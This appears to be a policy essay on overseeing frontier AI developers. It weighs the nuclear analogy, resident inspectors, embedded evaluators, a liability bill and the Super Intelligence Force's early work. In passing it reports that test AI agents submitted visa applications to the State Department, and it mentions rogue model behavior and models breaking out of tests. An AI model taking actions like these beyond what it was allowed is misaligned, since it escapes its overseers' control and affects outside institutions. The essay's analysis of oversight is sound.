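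Hatz's review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. She included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely, so works by writers who had decided the comparison was worthless were unlikely to qualify.

Daalder's essay uses the comparison in the third way, to make a radical idea discussable. It succeeds, but it does not explain how the EU or the United States would hold a model.

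### Licenses and resident inspectors

Many people who accept that frontier AI is a matter of national security still prefer supervision to ownership. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, think governments now see the most advanced systems as strategic assets and argue for independent oversight. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, say that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks. The domestic studies are the most optimistic group in Hatz's review. They recommend one outside regulator with clear powers, and some suggest that private auditors could check security under public supervision while officials test the most dangerous capabilities.

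The nuclear industry has a useful tool in resident inspectors, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at power reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They work for the government but have offices inside the plant and can go almost anywhere in it. Plant employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Y-12 needed this kind of rule when guards saw a security test in advance. Inspectors move on after several years so that they don't become too close to the operator.

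A resident inspector at an AI company could check, without reading the weights, how many people can copy them, how often someone uses the emergency exception, whether approvers read the requests they approve, and whether the limits on outgoing data are switched on. Outsiders now have to take all of this on trust. Four inspectors at each of five companies would cost $6 million a year if each inspector cost $300,000. That is more than half of the federal testing center's budget but very little for a government that has considered buying shares in the companies.

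Inspectors would bring problems too. Foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them, because they would know where a company's defenses were weakest. Inspectors would also learn trade secrets that a rival company would pay for. An inspector can only report a failure, so someone else must have the power to act on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a plant's license, but no federal agency licenses the security of frontier weights.

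The companies have begun to let outsiders in without a licensing law. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. OpenAI invites them, and they mainly study what its models do. That could help with models that break out of tests, but someone would still need to check whether a thief could get in.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which seems unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. A better criticism is that the power applies at release, and a thief could copy the model months earlier.

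### What the Super Intelligence Force has said

In October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Two of its four leaders come from intelligence and defense, which is the balance Leicht warned about. They are its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

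The force met officially for the first time on October 15 and adopted its charter. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force asked the President's science advisers to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last could cover who holds the model weights, but the leaders' public remarks suggest a narrower meaning. They have focused on making companies promptly report breaches and rogue behavior, after Anthropic's test agents submitted visa applications to the State Department. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

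Two days later, Clayton told an interviewer that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said the government should stay informed without holding developers back. Both remarks assume companies will keep their models. The Justice Department's task force, announced on November 5, takes a similar view. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI technology from misuse, including by foreign states.

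In the meantime the administration is relying on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, after meeting with officials in early December, the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee that will judge their compliance is due to meet by January 31, 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors unless the government arranges something else, and no law penalizes a company that breaks the accord. Defense contractors' promises about their computer security proved unreliable under a similar arrangement.

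The force has not announced any proposal for the government to own or hold model weights. MeriTalk reports that the force has 120 days from October 4, when Trump created it, to make its recommendations, which would make them due on February 1, 2027. Stan reports that the 120 days began with the charter, which would make them due on February 12.
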